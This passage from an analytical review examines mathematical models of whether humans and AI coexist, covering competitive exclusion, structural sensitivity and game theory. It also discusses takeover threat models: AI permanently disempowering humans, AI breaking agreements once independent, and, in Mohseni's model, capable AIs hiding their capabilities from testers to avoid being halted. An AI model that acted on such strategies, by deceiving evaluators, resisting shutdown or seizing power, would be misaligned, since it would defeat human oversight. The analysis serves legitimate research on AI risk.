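The simulations, by contrast, use a smaller model that allows for unequal effects and conflict. In Chakraborty's sensitivity analysis, the assumed strengths of the benefits to humans and to AI had the most influence on the coexistence score. Raising the benefit to humans from a very low level caused a sharp switch from likely AI domination to coexistence. The coexistence score was 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much, so extra damping did not always improve it.

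### Finding where the sign comes from

A reader judging such a model can ask whether the modeller assumed the sign of the interaction, derived it or let it change over time. If the modeller assumed it, the simplest test is to reverse it and solve the model again. Chakraborty's stability result still holds when the sign is reversed in the two-variable version, so it is not evidence for mutualism. In the predator-prey model, jobs no longer survive when the sign of AI's own growth rate is reversed, so the modeller needs to justify that rate.

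When a model derives the sign of the interaction instead of assuming it, the question becomes whether its inputs are right. In Korinek's model the inputs are productivity, upkeep and ownership, all of which a critic can try to measure. Mohseni's bargaining model also derives whether each side gains, based on what each could get without the other.

Even a correctly measured sign may change. Mian and colleagues give the example of plants that feed ants in exchange for protection. Too few ants protect the plant poorly, and too many do the plant more harm than good. *Environment‐Organism Feedbacks Drive Changes in Ecological Interactions* describes a population whose members help one another by clearing a toxin, then compete for nutrients once they have cleared it, so their interaction changes from positive to negative.

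AI could follow the same course if its first uses relieve human shortages and its later expansion takes up land and energy. Suppose the human equation is dH/dt = rH·H(1 − H + A − A²), and AI stays at a fixed level A:

| AI level A | Long-run human level H | Effect compared with no AI | Effect of slightly more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | helps | helps |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | helps | harms |
| 1.50 | 0.25 | harms | harms |
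| 1.70 | 0 | humans die out | none left to harm |

*MMinte* compares a population's growth alongside another population with its growth alone, which would give a plus sign at A = 0.75. Mian and colleagues define the sign by the effect of a small increase in the other population, which would give a minus sign. Both are correct, but only the second shows that further growth in AI will make humans worse off. A modeller who measured either sign at A = 0.25 and then held it fixed would predict coexistence at every level of AI.

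## Writing the contested resource into the equations

The competition equations do not track the resource the two sides compete for. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, called such equations more phenomenological than mechanistic, because they summarise the harm each population does to the other without specifying what causes it.

The alternative is to add the resource that both populations deplete as a third variable. This takes more information: how fast the resource arrives, how fast each population consumes it, how each population's growth responds to it, and how fast each population dies off. Tilman reports that the ecologist Robert MacArthur warned that such models lose generality because each must be built for particular species. That loss matters little in a model with only two parties, and a critic can try to measure each input.

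### One resource, two populations

Let R be the amount of some resource, such as energy, that is available to whoever can take it up. It arrives at a constant rate S. Each population grows by what it takes up, minus its upkeep:

dH/dt = H(uH·R − mH)

dA/dt = A(uA·R − mA)

dR/dt = S − uH·R·H − uA·R·A

The u's are uptake rates and the m's are upkeep. A population neither grows nor shrinks when R = m/u, a level ecologists write as R*.

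Suppose humans and AI both have an uptake of 1, but upkeep is 0.5 for humans and 0.4 for AI. Humans then break even at R = 0.5 and AI at R = 0.4. With S = 1, humans alone grow until H = 2, when R has fallen to 0.5. A small amount of AI added at that point grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. As AI spreads, it pushes R below 0.5 and the human population starts to decline. AI stops growing only when R reaches 0.4, and at that level the human population shrinks at a rate of 0.1 until no one is left.

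| Supply S | Humans before AI | R before AI | Humans in the long run | AI in the long run | R in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 0.4 |

More supply does not save humans. It increases the AI population, which grows until R is back at 0.4, too low for humans to maintain their numbers. Extra supply also does not slow the replacement. Humans grow at rate R − 0.5 and AI at rate R − 0.4. These rates differ by 0.1 at every value of R, so the ratio of humans to AI halves about every seven units of time. The same is true if the resource regrows from its own stock, as fish do in the standard fishery model that *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) describes.

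This is the competitive exclusion principle. *Interaction in a Chemostat* (Wolkowicz, Ballyk and Daoussis, 1995) states that when any number of microbe populations live on one constantly supplied nutrient, at most one survives. The survivor is the one that can live on the lowest level of the resource. It need not be the one that reaches the largest numbers, as the textbook chapter *Competition* points out. If AI had an uptake of 2 and an upkeep of 0.8, it would still break even at 0.4 and exclude humans, but with S = 1 it would settle at 1.25, below the 2 that humans had reached.

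A supply that never stops growing is a partial exception. If S grows at a steady rate g, AI grows at the same rate, which holds R at 0.4 + g. Human numbers then grow if g is above 0.1, although humans still become an ever smaller share of the total. Land and energy cannot grow exponentially forever, so a growing supply only postpones the decline in human numbers.

The model also shows how leaving out the resource can mislead a modeller. If R adjusts quickly, humans stop growing when H + A = 2S, and AI stops growing when H + A = 2.5S. These are the stopping conditions of the competition equations with a = b = 1, KH = 2S and KA = 2.5S. With other uptake rates, a is uA/uH and b is uH/uA, so ab is always 1. Stable coexistence requires ab below 1, and an outcome that depends on the starting point requires ab above 1, so sharing a single resource in this way rules out both. The earlier coexistence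 example with a = b = 0.5 must therefore involve a second resource or some other limit on growth, even though neither appears explicitly in its equations.

The evidence for the exclusion principle in nature is mixed. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) describe it as experimentally confirmed but also cite work that disputes it, and Simha (2022) argues that it has survived in ecology despite evidence against its predictions. The derivation is sound, so if populations coexist on what looks like one resource, one of its assumptions has failed. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, list several of these assumptions: the populations affect each other only through the resource, the resource is uniform in quality and evenly mixed, and nothing outside the system varies over time.

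### Changes that let humans persist

Suppose humans can also live off a second resource, crops, which arrive at rate S2 and which AI cannot use. If Q is the level of crops, human growth becomes R + Q − 0.5. AI still holds R at 0.4, so the human population settles where Q = 0.1, which gives H = 10·S2. With S = 1 and S2 = 0.05, H = 0.5 and A = 2. If S2 rises above 0.25 while S stays at 1, humans become numerous enough to push R below 0.4, and AI dies out. Whether humans and AI coexist or one excludes the other therefore depends on the relative supply of the two resources, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) shows for two resources in general. Any increase in the contested resource still goes entirely to AI. With S2 = 0.05, raising S from 1 to 10 leaves H at 0.5 and increases A from 2 to 24.5.

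A second resource does not help humans if AI is better at living on both. If AI could use farmland for solar power as readily as humans use it for food, its growth rate would be R + Q − 0.4, which is always 0.1 above the human rate. Tilman shows that two populations can stably share two resources only if each consumes relatively more of the resource that more limits its own growth. If each instead consumes relatively more of the resource that more limits the other, which population survives depends on the starting conditions.

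Suppose a share q of the supply is reserved for humans, who live on nothing else. Humans settle at 2qS and AI at 2.5(1 − q)S. With S = 1 and q = 0.5, humans settle at 1, half their number before AI. Doubling S brings them back to 2, so extra supply does help here. Korinek's result that humans need a large enough share of the rent from the scarce factor follows the same logic. The modeller sets the share in both models, and neither includes a reason for AI or its owners to keep respecting it.

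Giving humans first access to the resource can protect them as well as a fixed share would. *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019) studies consumers that take the same resource in a fixed order, and finds that the second can live on the leftovers if it breaks even at a lower resource level than the first. If humans come first, they reduce R to 0.5 and AI can live on what remains. AI then does not affect human numbers, and any increase in supply goes to humans. If AI comes first, it reduces R to 0.4 and humans die out.

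**Crowding.** Suppose AI systems get in each other's way, for example by overloading the same power grids, so that uptake per unit of AI falls to R/(1 + 0.1A). AI then needs a higher R as it becomes more numerous. At R = 0.5 it stops growing at A = 2.5, where it uses 1 unit of supply, and humans can live on the rest:

| Supply S | Humans without AI | Humans with AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
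| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 2.5 |

This reverses the earlier conclusion about supply, because everything above S = 1 now goes to humans. Crowding among humans instead of AI would not save them, since a few humans among AI are not crowded and would still face R = 0.4. *Crowding effects promote coexistence in the chemostat* (De Leenheer, Angeli and Sontag, 2003) analyses a microbial version, and Lobry, Mazenc and Rapaport (2007) report that the dependence of growth on a population's own density alone can explain coexistence.

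In the equations above, fluctuations in S don't affect who wins, because R cancels out of the difference between the growth rates. R no longer cancels if uptake levels off when the resource is plentiful. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (Burkart, Willeke and Frey, 2022) studies such a model with a resource that switches on and off. One species has the lower break-even level, and the other grows faster when the resource is plentiful. The first wins if the gaps in supply are short, both persist if the gaps are longer, the second wins if they are longer still, and both die out if they are too long. If AI is the faster grower, an unsteady supply could therefore let it win even with the higher break-even level.

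### A model in which nobody dies out

Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, reach the opposite conclusion from a model that also tracks resources. They allow any number of populations and resources, and find that the state in which all the populations coexist is always stable. Each population follows

dN/dt = r·N(1 − N/K)

where K is a weighted sum of the resource levels. Consumption lowers the resources, which lowers every population's K.

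This result follows from the assumption that resources affect only K. When a population is very small, N/K is close to zero and the population grows at its full rate r, however scarce the resources are. Every population therefore passes the invasion test. In the one-resource model above, a very small human population grows at rate R − 0.5, which is negative whenever AI has pushed R below 0.5. If Garvey and Fowler's r depended on the resource in this way, humans could fail the test in their model too.

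Garvey and Fowler explain the contrast with the classical equations differently. They regard the classical model as one of aggression and warfare, and resource competition as passive, since "the competitors might starve, but they do not fight". But humans also disappear in the one-resource model, where the two populations affect each other only by using up R. Extinction without fighting requires only that a small population can starve, which Garvey and Fowler's equation prevents.

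The coexistence result gives little indication of how many humans survive. Suppose one resource refills at a rate of 1 − R and each unit of either population consumes it at rate R. Let the carrying capacities be KH = R for humans and KA = gR for AI, where g is the number of AI units that can live on what supports one human. Humans alone settle at 0.62, but they fall to 0.26 if g = 10, to 0.03 if g = 1,000, and to 0.001 if g is a million. All of these count as coexistence in the model, but the last is a loss of more than 99.8% of the human population. The assumption behind the result is most plausible where a small group can always secure what it needs, for instance because it owns enough land. Where people have to buy food and energy at prices set by AI demand, even a small group can go short.

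### Help that AI must share and help that serves every copy

Human help can be a contested resource. Lo and Zhao model the repair that rewards helpful AI systems after a failure in two ways. In the rival version, humans divide a fixed total repair capacity among all the AI instances, so what one instance receives is no longer available to the others. In the non-rival version, each instance receives the same amount however many there are.

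Suppose failures occur in 5% of AI generations, helping costs an AI 10% of its resources, and humans restore 98% of helpful instances but only 2% of self-directed ones. Lo and Zhao's formula for the aligned share that selection favours is then approximately

aligned share = 0.48 − 0.99 × (AI's own repair capacity)/(human repair capacity per instance)

with a minimum of zero. Let AI's own capacity be 0.1 and human capacity per instance start at 1, and measure the AI population relative to its starting size:

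| AI population | Aligned share if instances divide the help | Aligned share if the help serves every instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.38 |

In the middle column, alignment disappears even though AI is no better at repairing itself and humans are no worse at recognising helpful systems. As human help is spread more thinly, self-repair accounts for more of each recovery, and the extra help no longer outweighs what AI gives up to earn it. Lo and Zhao prove that the loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it cannot, failures repeatedly reduce the AI population and alignment can return. If AI cannot repair itself at all, the last term in the formula is zero and dilution does not affect the aligned share.

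The table shows the share that selection favours at each population size. The actual share would lag behind the favoured share, as in the earlier examples of slow adjustment.

The choice between the two versions can decide whether humans survive. Suppose AI can outgrow humans unaided, and humans need some alignment to keep growing once AI is abundant. If AI instances divide the help, human numbers tend to zero with probability one. If the help serves every instance, humans can win or lose the race described earlier. AI growth can then undermine alignment only by reducing the number of humans available to do repairs.

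Lo and Zhao's example of non-rival help is a software patch, which serves every system that runs the software. Corrections to shared model weights and published fixes for security flaws are also non-rival. Replacement chips, emergency electricity, money and technicians' hours are rival. Many recoveries need both kinds of help. After a fault that damages hardware in many data centres, engineers need to find the cause only once, but someone has to replace each broken part. The scarcer input limits the recovery, so a modeller should use the non-rival version only if AI systems could recover with information alone.

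The table assumes 98% accuracy in both columns, which may be too high for non-rival help because a patch that is easy to copy may be hard to keep from self-directed systems. Help encourages alignment only if helpful systems get more of it than self-directed ones. If humans restored 75% of helpful instances and 25% of self-directed ones, the favoured aligned share would be zero in both columns, even at the starting population. Non-rival help therefore protects alignment from AI growth only if humans can still withhold it, for example through licences or control over who can install an update.

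## Testing the shape of the curves

The predator-prey equations, seen earlier in the job-displacement model, cycle endlessly only if prey grow at the same proportional rate however many there are and each predator eats exactly in proportion to the number of prey. Suppose prey grow at a rate of 1 and predators die at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, so that a small cycle takes about 20 units. If crowding slows prey growth by 1% at the equilibrium, the swings halve in size about every 140 units and both populations settle down. If instead predators become slightly full, and each eats 1% less at the equilibrium than strict proportion implies, the swings double in size about every 140 units.

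Few measurements could detect a 1% difference between the curves, yet it determines whether the populations settle, cycle or swing ever more widely. This is called structural sensitivity, where replacing one functional form with another that looks nearly the same greatly changes the predictions.

### Three feeding curves that look alike

Fussmann and Blasius (2005), in *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure*, studied a model that includes both crowding and fullness:

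dx/dt = r·x(1 − x/K) − f(x)·y

dy/dt = f(x)·y − m·y

Here x is the number of prey, y the number of predators, K the carrying capacity for prey, and m the death rate of predators. The feeding curve f(x) gives how much each predator eats when there are x prey. Fussmann and Blasius compared three curves, all of which start at zero, rise and level off. Holling's curve assumes that predators divide their time between finding and handling prey, and Ivlev's assumes that digestion limits how much they eat. The third, a hyperbolic tangent, has no biological derivation.

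With r = 1 and m = 0.1, the curves give these values:

| Feeding curve | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 4 | Equilibrium unstable above K = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holling: 3.05x/(1 + 2.68x) | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| Ivlev: 1 − e^(−2x) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Tangent: 0.99·tanh(1.48x) | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 10.12 |

*Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the calculation and is the source of the last column. The curves never differ by more than about 0.11, but the critical carrying capacities differ by a factor of 23. At K = 5, the populations cycle with Holling's or Ivlev's curve. With the tangent curve, they can either cycle or settle, depending on where they start. With a large K, some cycles take prey down to about 10^(−60), a level at which any real population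 would be extinct.

The difference comes from the slope of each curve near the equilibrium. If prey increase by 1% from that point, each predator eats 0.91% more with Holling's curve, 0.95% more with Ivlev's and 0.99% more with the tangent. Because feeding rises by less than 1% in each case, each prey animal is slightly safer in a larger population, so an increase in prey tends to continue. Crowding counteracts this, but its effect weakens as K rises.

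Judging the curves by eye is therefore a poor test of their similarity. The equilibrium lies at an x between 0.04 and 0.07, where Holling's curve is almost twice as high as the tangent, although the gap looks tiny on a graph that runs from 0 to 4. When Wyse and colleagues refitted the other two curves to Holling's using only values of x up to 0.1, the critical capacities became 0.45, 0.46 and 0.77. The refitted tangent levels off at 0.37 and Holling's curve at 1.14, so the curves now look very different, even though they give similar predictions about stability.

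Wyse and colleagues also tried the original approach in a second model, in which the predators' carrying capacity depends on the number of prey. The critical capacities were 5.6, 12.1 and 26.4, so the sensitivity occurs in more than one pair of equations.

### Which predictions depend on the curve

*Does structural sensitivity alter complexity–stability relationships?* (Aldebert, Nerini and colleagues, 2016) compared Holling's and Ivlev's curves in simulated food webs of 20 to 60 species. The choice of curve had little effect on how often every species survived. But among the webs where every species survived, 25–80% settled to a steady state with Holling's curve, depending on the web's size and density, compared with 98–99% with Ivlev's. Changing the curves' parameters by up to 20% had much less effect than changing the formula.

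A model can therefore reliably predict which species survive without reliably predicting whether their populations hold steady. Making the curves agree more closely on one can make them disagree more on the other. In 30-species webs, a fit that concentrated on scarce prey reduced the share of steady webs under Ivlev's curve from 98% to 51%, close to the 43% under Holling's. But it also raised the share of webs with an extinction from 83% to 93%, further from Holling's 86%.

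Three formulas are a small sample of the curves that data would allow. Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, present a way to test all of them at once. The modeller fits a curve, sets a margin of error around it, and accepts every curve that stays inside the margin, has the right general shape and doesn't bend too sharply. (Without a limit on bending, a tiny wiggle could have any slope.)

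There are infinitely many such curves, but the stability of an equilibrium depends only on its position and on the level and slope of each curve there. The modeller can therefore work out which combinations of these numbers are possible, and what share p of them makes the equilibrium stable. Adamson and Morozov define the degree of structural sensitivity as 4p(1 − p). It is 0 if the equilibrium is stable for all the combinations or for none, 0.36 if it is stable for 90% or 10% of them, and 1 if it is stable for half.

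The example is a food chain with two uncertain curves, each with a margin of error equal to a tenth of its maximum. On average, the degree is 0.21 when only the bottom species' growth curve varies and 0.33 when only the top predator's feeding curve does. Better data on the predator's feeding would therefore do more to settle the prediction. The share p depends on how the modeller weights the combinations, so it is not the probability that a real food chain is stable. The method also cannot detect a second stable outcome far from the equilibrium.

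### Strong noise makes the choice matter less

Barraquand (2022), in *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, put the same three feeding curves into the same equations and added random shocks to the growth of both populations. The shocks had a standard deviation of about 25% per unit of time. At K = 0.5, only Holling's curve gives lasting cycles without the shocks, but all three curves gave large, similar swings once the shocks were added.

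Barraquand explains that stability analysis shows whether a disturbance shrinks or grows, but not how fast. At K = 0.5, a disturbance takes about 11 units of time to halve with the tangent curve and 23 with Ivlev's. With Holling's, it grows, but takes about 140 units to double. New shocks arrive long before any of these processes has finished, so the curves would be hard to tell apart by watching the populations.

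When Barraquand reduced the shocks to 10%, small differences between the curves reappeared. Wyse and colleagues added noise to the feeding curve itself, which reduced the sensitivity in their second model but did not remove it. Barraquand accepts that other models may remain sensitive even under strong noise.

The two sides answer different questions. Fussmann and Blasius show that a good fit to feeding data does not determine the point at which a steady equilibrium changes to cycles. Barraquand shows that, in a noisy enough environment, populations on either side of that point behave similarly.

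Barraquand's result is less reassuring about whether humans survive at all. Noise can hide the difference between swings that slowly fade and swings that last, but a small population that grows on average and one that shrinks on average still have different long-run outcomes. Lo and Zhao's model includes random AI failures and still has a sharp threshold for human survival.

### The ceiling on AI's influence

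In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth rate of the human population per generation is

G + E × (benefit × aligned share − harm × (1 − aligned share))

where G is human growth without AI. E is exposure, which measures how strongly AI affects humans. It is zero without AI and rises with the amount of AI per human. Lo and Zhao do not choose a formula for this curve. They assume only that it keeps rising, either without limit or towards a ceiling L.

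If AI can outgrow humans without their help, the aligned share that humans need in the long run is

required share = (harm − G/L)/(benefit + harm)

Suppose harm and benefit are both 0.05 and G is 0.02. The table compares three possible exposure curves, where n is the amount of AI per human:

| Exposure curve | n = 0.01 | n = 1 | n = 100 | Ceiling L | Required aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
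| ln(1 + n) | 0.0100 | 0.69 | 4.62 | none | 0.5 |
| n/(1 + n) | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.3 |
| n/(1 + 2.5n) | 0.0098 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 |

At n = 0.01, even an entirely self-directed AI population would reduce human growth by about 0.05 percentage points per generation under all three curves. Their predictions differ by about a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in any population data. Yet if selection favours an aligned share of 0.4, humans die out under the first curve and keep growing under the other two. Human growth turns negative under the first curve once n passes 6.4, but never falls below 1% per generation under the second.

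A ceiling of 0.4 also determines much of the result, because AI can then never reduce human growth by more than 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which is the growth humans would have without AI. Modellers who use such a ceiling need a reason why unlimited amounts of self-directed AI could do no more harm than that, and those who use no ceiling need a reason why the harm would keep increasing. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, partly because AI's effects on human population growth are hard to estimate.

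They also apply the same exposure curve to harm and benefit. If harm levelled off at 1 but benefit at 0.4, perhaps because people can use only so much help, the required share would rise from 0.3 to 0.43.

### Free and paid-for autonomy

The shape of a curve can also determine whether humans get any warning. Lo and Zhao consider two ways for AI to become better at repairing itself after a failure. The improvement either requires no resources or uses resources that AI systems could otherwise use to grow.

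Suppose failures occur in 5% of AI generations, helping humans uses 10% of an AI's resources, and humans restore 95% of helpful instances but only 5% of self-directed ones. If AIs cannot repair themselves, selection favours an aligned share of 0.45. If they can, and self-repair uses no resources, this share falls linearly as their repair capacity rises, as in the earlier formula, and reaches zero when that capacity is 42% of humans'. Someone measuring alignment as AI capacity rose could detect the decline before the share reached zero.

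If self-repair takes resources, AI can protect itself either by helping humans or by investing in its own repair. With human repair capacity set to 1, helping humans adds 0.9 units of repair for 10% of an AI's resources, or 9 units per unit of resources. The favoured aligned share stays at 0.45 as long as investing in self-repair adds less than 9 units per unit of resources, and drops to zero once it adds more. AI still spends about 4.5% of its resources on protection after the drop, but all of it goes to self-repair.

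The jump depends on another straight line, because Lo and Zhao assume that each extra unit of investment buys the same amount of repair. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that an AI which invests 2% of its resources gets half as much repair as the straight line would give:

| Repair bought by the first unit of investment | Favoured aligned share, constant returns | Favoured aligned share, diminishing returns |
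|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

Diminishing returns make the loss of alignment gradual instead of sudden. If returns diminished more slowly, the decline would be steeper, but it would still not be a jump. In both versions, self-repair eliminates alignment if it takes few enough resources, but this happens without warning only when returns are constant.

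### A procedure for testing the curves

A modeller can test each curve in four steps, illustrated here with the curve that describes how human population growth slows as numbers rise. *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* gives two standard choices for such a curve, the logistic and the Gompertz. If the carrying capacity is 1 and the human population is H, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − H) under the logistic curve and r·ln(1/H) under the Gompertz curve.

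1. **List the acceptable curves.** The list should include every curve that is consistent with what is known, even if nobody has a theory behind it. Known limits can rule some out. With r at 2% a year, a human population at a millionth of its normal size would grow by 28% a year under the Gompertz curve. That is impossible if H counts people, but it may be possible if H is income.
2. **Match them on level and slope.** Otherwise the test mixes up the shape of a curve with its parameters. Wyse and colleagues recommend fitting every curve to the data, finding the equilibrium, and then fitting again with more data or more weight near it. This works for questions about that equilibrium. In Lo and Zhao's model, the three exposure curves have the same level and slope when AI is scarce, but human survival depends on their height when it is abundant.
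3. **Rerun the model with each curve.** Everything else should stay the same, including the starting point and the date at which the modeller reads off the result. If there may be more than one stable outcome, each curve needs several starting points.
4. **Compare outcomes, not fit.** Two curves that fit the data equally well can still disagree about whether humans survive.

The logistic and Gompertz curves have the same level and slope at H = 1. Suppose that AI reduces the proportional growth rate of humans by a constant amount:

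| Reduction in growth, as a multiple of r | Long-run H, logistic | Long-run H, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 |

Both curves predict a loss of about 10% under light pressure, so this result does not depend on which one is used. Under heavy pressure, humans die out with one curve and survive with the other. Whether they survive depends on how fast H can grow once it is small, so more data from near H = 1 would not settle which curve is right.

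## Choosing how the parties decide: calculation, repetition or selection

The same payoffs can lead to war or peace depending on how the parties decide. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a game that shows this well. Humanity and an AI with conflicting goals each choose once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs, in thousands and with humans first, are:

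| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5 by attacking and 3 otherwise. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if neither attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

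Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one, and that attacking beats defending. They argue that current law makes matters worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. An AI with unwanted goals can therefore expect deletion, and the threat of further punishment won't deter it. They acknowledge that other games could fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

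### Playing once and playing repeatedly

Now suppose the two sides play this game again and again. Each leaves the other alone until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Let w be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the current one. Lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − w). Attacking brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Peace is at least as good if

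w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A party may give the future less weight because it is impatient or because there may be no next round. For a perfectly patient party, w = 0.5 means that each round has an even chance of being the last. If peace yields only 1.5 per round instead of 3, the threshold rises to 3.5/4 = 0.875, so peace between perfectly patient parties requires that each round have at most a one in eight chance of being the last. Above the threshold, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because two parties that expect each other to attack will still attack.

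Changing a payoff can have a similar effect without any repetition. Suppose the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent is only 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the attack would destroy power stations or chip factories that the attacker needs. Each side then does best by doing whatever the other does, so the game has two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack, as in the Stag Hunt.

For repeated play to bring peace, the victim of an attack must also survive to retaliate. Attacks in Salib and Goldstein's model are permanent, so repeating their original game would not bring peace. They propose giving the parties smaller interactions to repeat instead.

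### Contracts between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine.

Without contracts, a trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With contracts, a party that cheats gets 2 instead of 5, and its victim gets 2 instead of 0. The penalty alone would leave two equilibria, as in the previous example. With compensation as well, each party does best by keeping its word, whatever the other does.

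Each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade beats attack after 1,667 rounds. They ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. However, if each round's payoff is worth w times the previous round's, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, they must value a payoff a year away at 80% or more of the same payoff today. If they trade yearly, they must value it at more than 99.94%.

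The same calculation applies to perfectly patient parties if trade becomes less valuable over time. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the previous one, the total never exceeds 3,000. Mohseni objects to the proposal on these grounds, arguing that the gains from trading with humans vanish as AI stops depending on them. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful trading partners for a long time, because even an AI that is better at every task might pay humans to do some of them and spend its own time on more valuable work. They accept that the rights would do little good once AI no longer gained from such trades.

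Their calculation also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 whenever it attacks, so it loses its earnings from earlier trades. In their three-round example, each trade is worth 4 and an attack on a trading partner is worth 10, so three trades bring 12 and peace holds. But an attacker that kept the 8 from its first two trades would finish with 18. In that case, if both sides knew which round was the last, both would attack in it. Expecting this, they would attack in the first round instead, so peace would need a relationship with no known end.

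Even when trade is worth more than attack, a party that expects an attack does better by attacking first. The table shows how much suspicion peace can survive if the other side either attacks at the start or trades throughout:

| Number of trades | Total value of trade | Trading is better if the chance of an attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

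At 1,667 trades, almost any doubt would start a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace is the natural outcome because trade would be worth far more than attack. The table supports this if the value of trade is well above 6,000. Salib and Goldstein also suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

They reject a simpler right not to be shut down, partly because its effect depends heavily on the payoffs. Under this right, humans would still exploit AIs, but less harshly. AIs would submit only if submitting gave them more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this exploitation to leaving AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. The right only moves value from humans to AIs, so it can work only if a one-sided human attack is worth more than 4,000 to begin with, for example 5,000 but not 3,999.

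### Why calculating parties might still fight

War destroys resources that both sides want, so they should prefer a deal. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model to examine why humans and AI might fail to make such a deal. One reason is private information. An even split still satisfies both sides if each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, because each then expects 48% from war. If each puts its chance at 70%, each expects 56%, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreement about the odds especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and humans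 and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently.

Testing AI systems more carefully would help only if they revealed what they could do. In Mohseni's model, humans would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and each expects to lose less by hiding its capabilities than it would gain by continuing, all of them hide, including the aligned ones.

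The other reason is that a side growing in power may be unable to make a credible promise. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% this year to 90% next year, and that a war would permanently reduce yearly output by 20%. From next year, the AI could expect 72% of current output from fighting, so it would leave humans at most 28%. Humans who fight now can expect 40% every year. Over any period longer than six years, they would do better by fighting now, even if the AI gave them everything this year. A permanent even split would be better for both sides than war now, but the AI would gain by breaking it next year.

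Goldstein expects AI power to grow in sudden jumps, which makes this problem worse, and suggests capping increases in capability. A war could also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare civilians or respect a border because both sides have civilians and territory, but AI systems may have neither.

### Foresight without commitment

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to a decision that humans might face. After reaching an agreement with AI, humans can halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep the agreed terms. If they continue the transition, the two sides bargain again under the new conditions.

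With the parameters in Mohseni's example, and an AI that doesn't care about humans, the first agreement gives humans 62% of the resources and a payoff of 0.84. The transition would raise the AI's output per unit of resources from 2 to 100. It would also make resources in human hands so much more productive that 19% of them would give humans the same payoff as before. Suppose the AI could then produce 90% as much without human help as with it, and had most of the bargaining power:

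| What happens | Human payoff | AI payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Humans look ahead and halt | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Humans expect the current division to last, and continue | 0.39 | 95 |
| Humans continue, and the AI is bound to leave them 20% | 0.86 | 80 |

The last outcome is better for both sides than halting. But once the AI is independent, it can get 90 without human help, so it has no reason to honour a promise that leaves it with 80. Foresighted humans therefore halt, which leaves them better off than continuing without a binding promise. Short-sighted humans go ahead because they expect to keep 62% of much more productive resources, but they end up with the 5% that the AI needs them to have in order to keep working.

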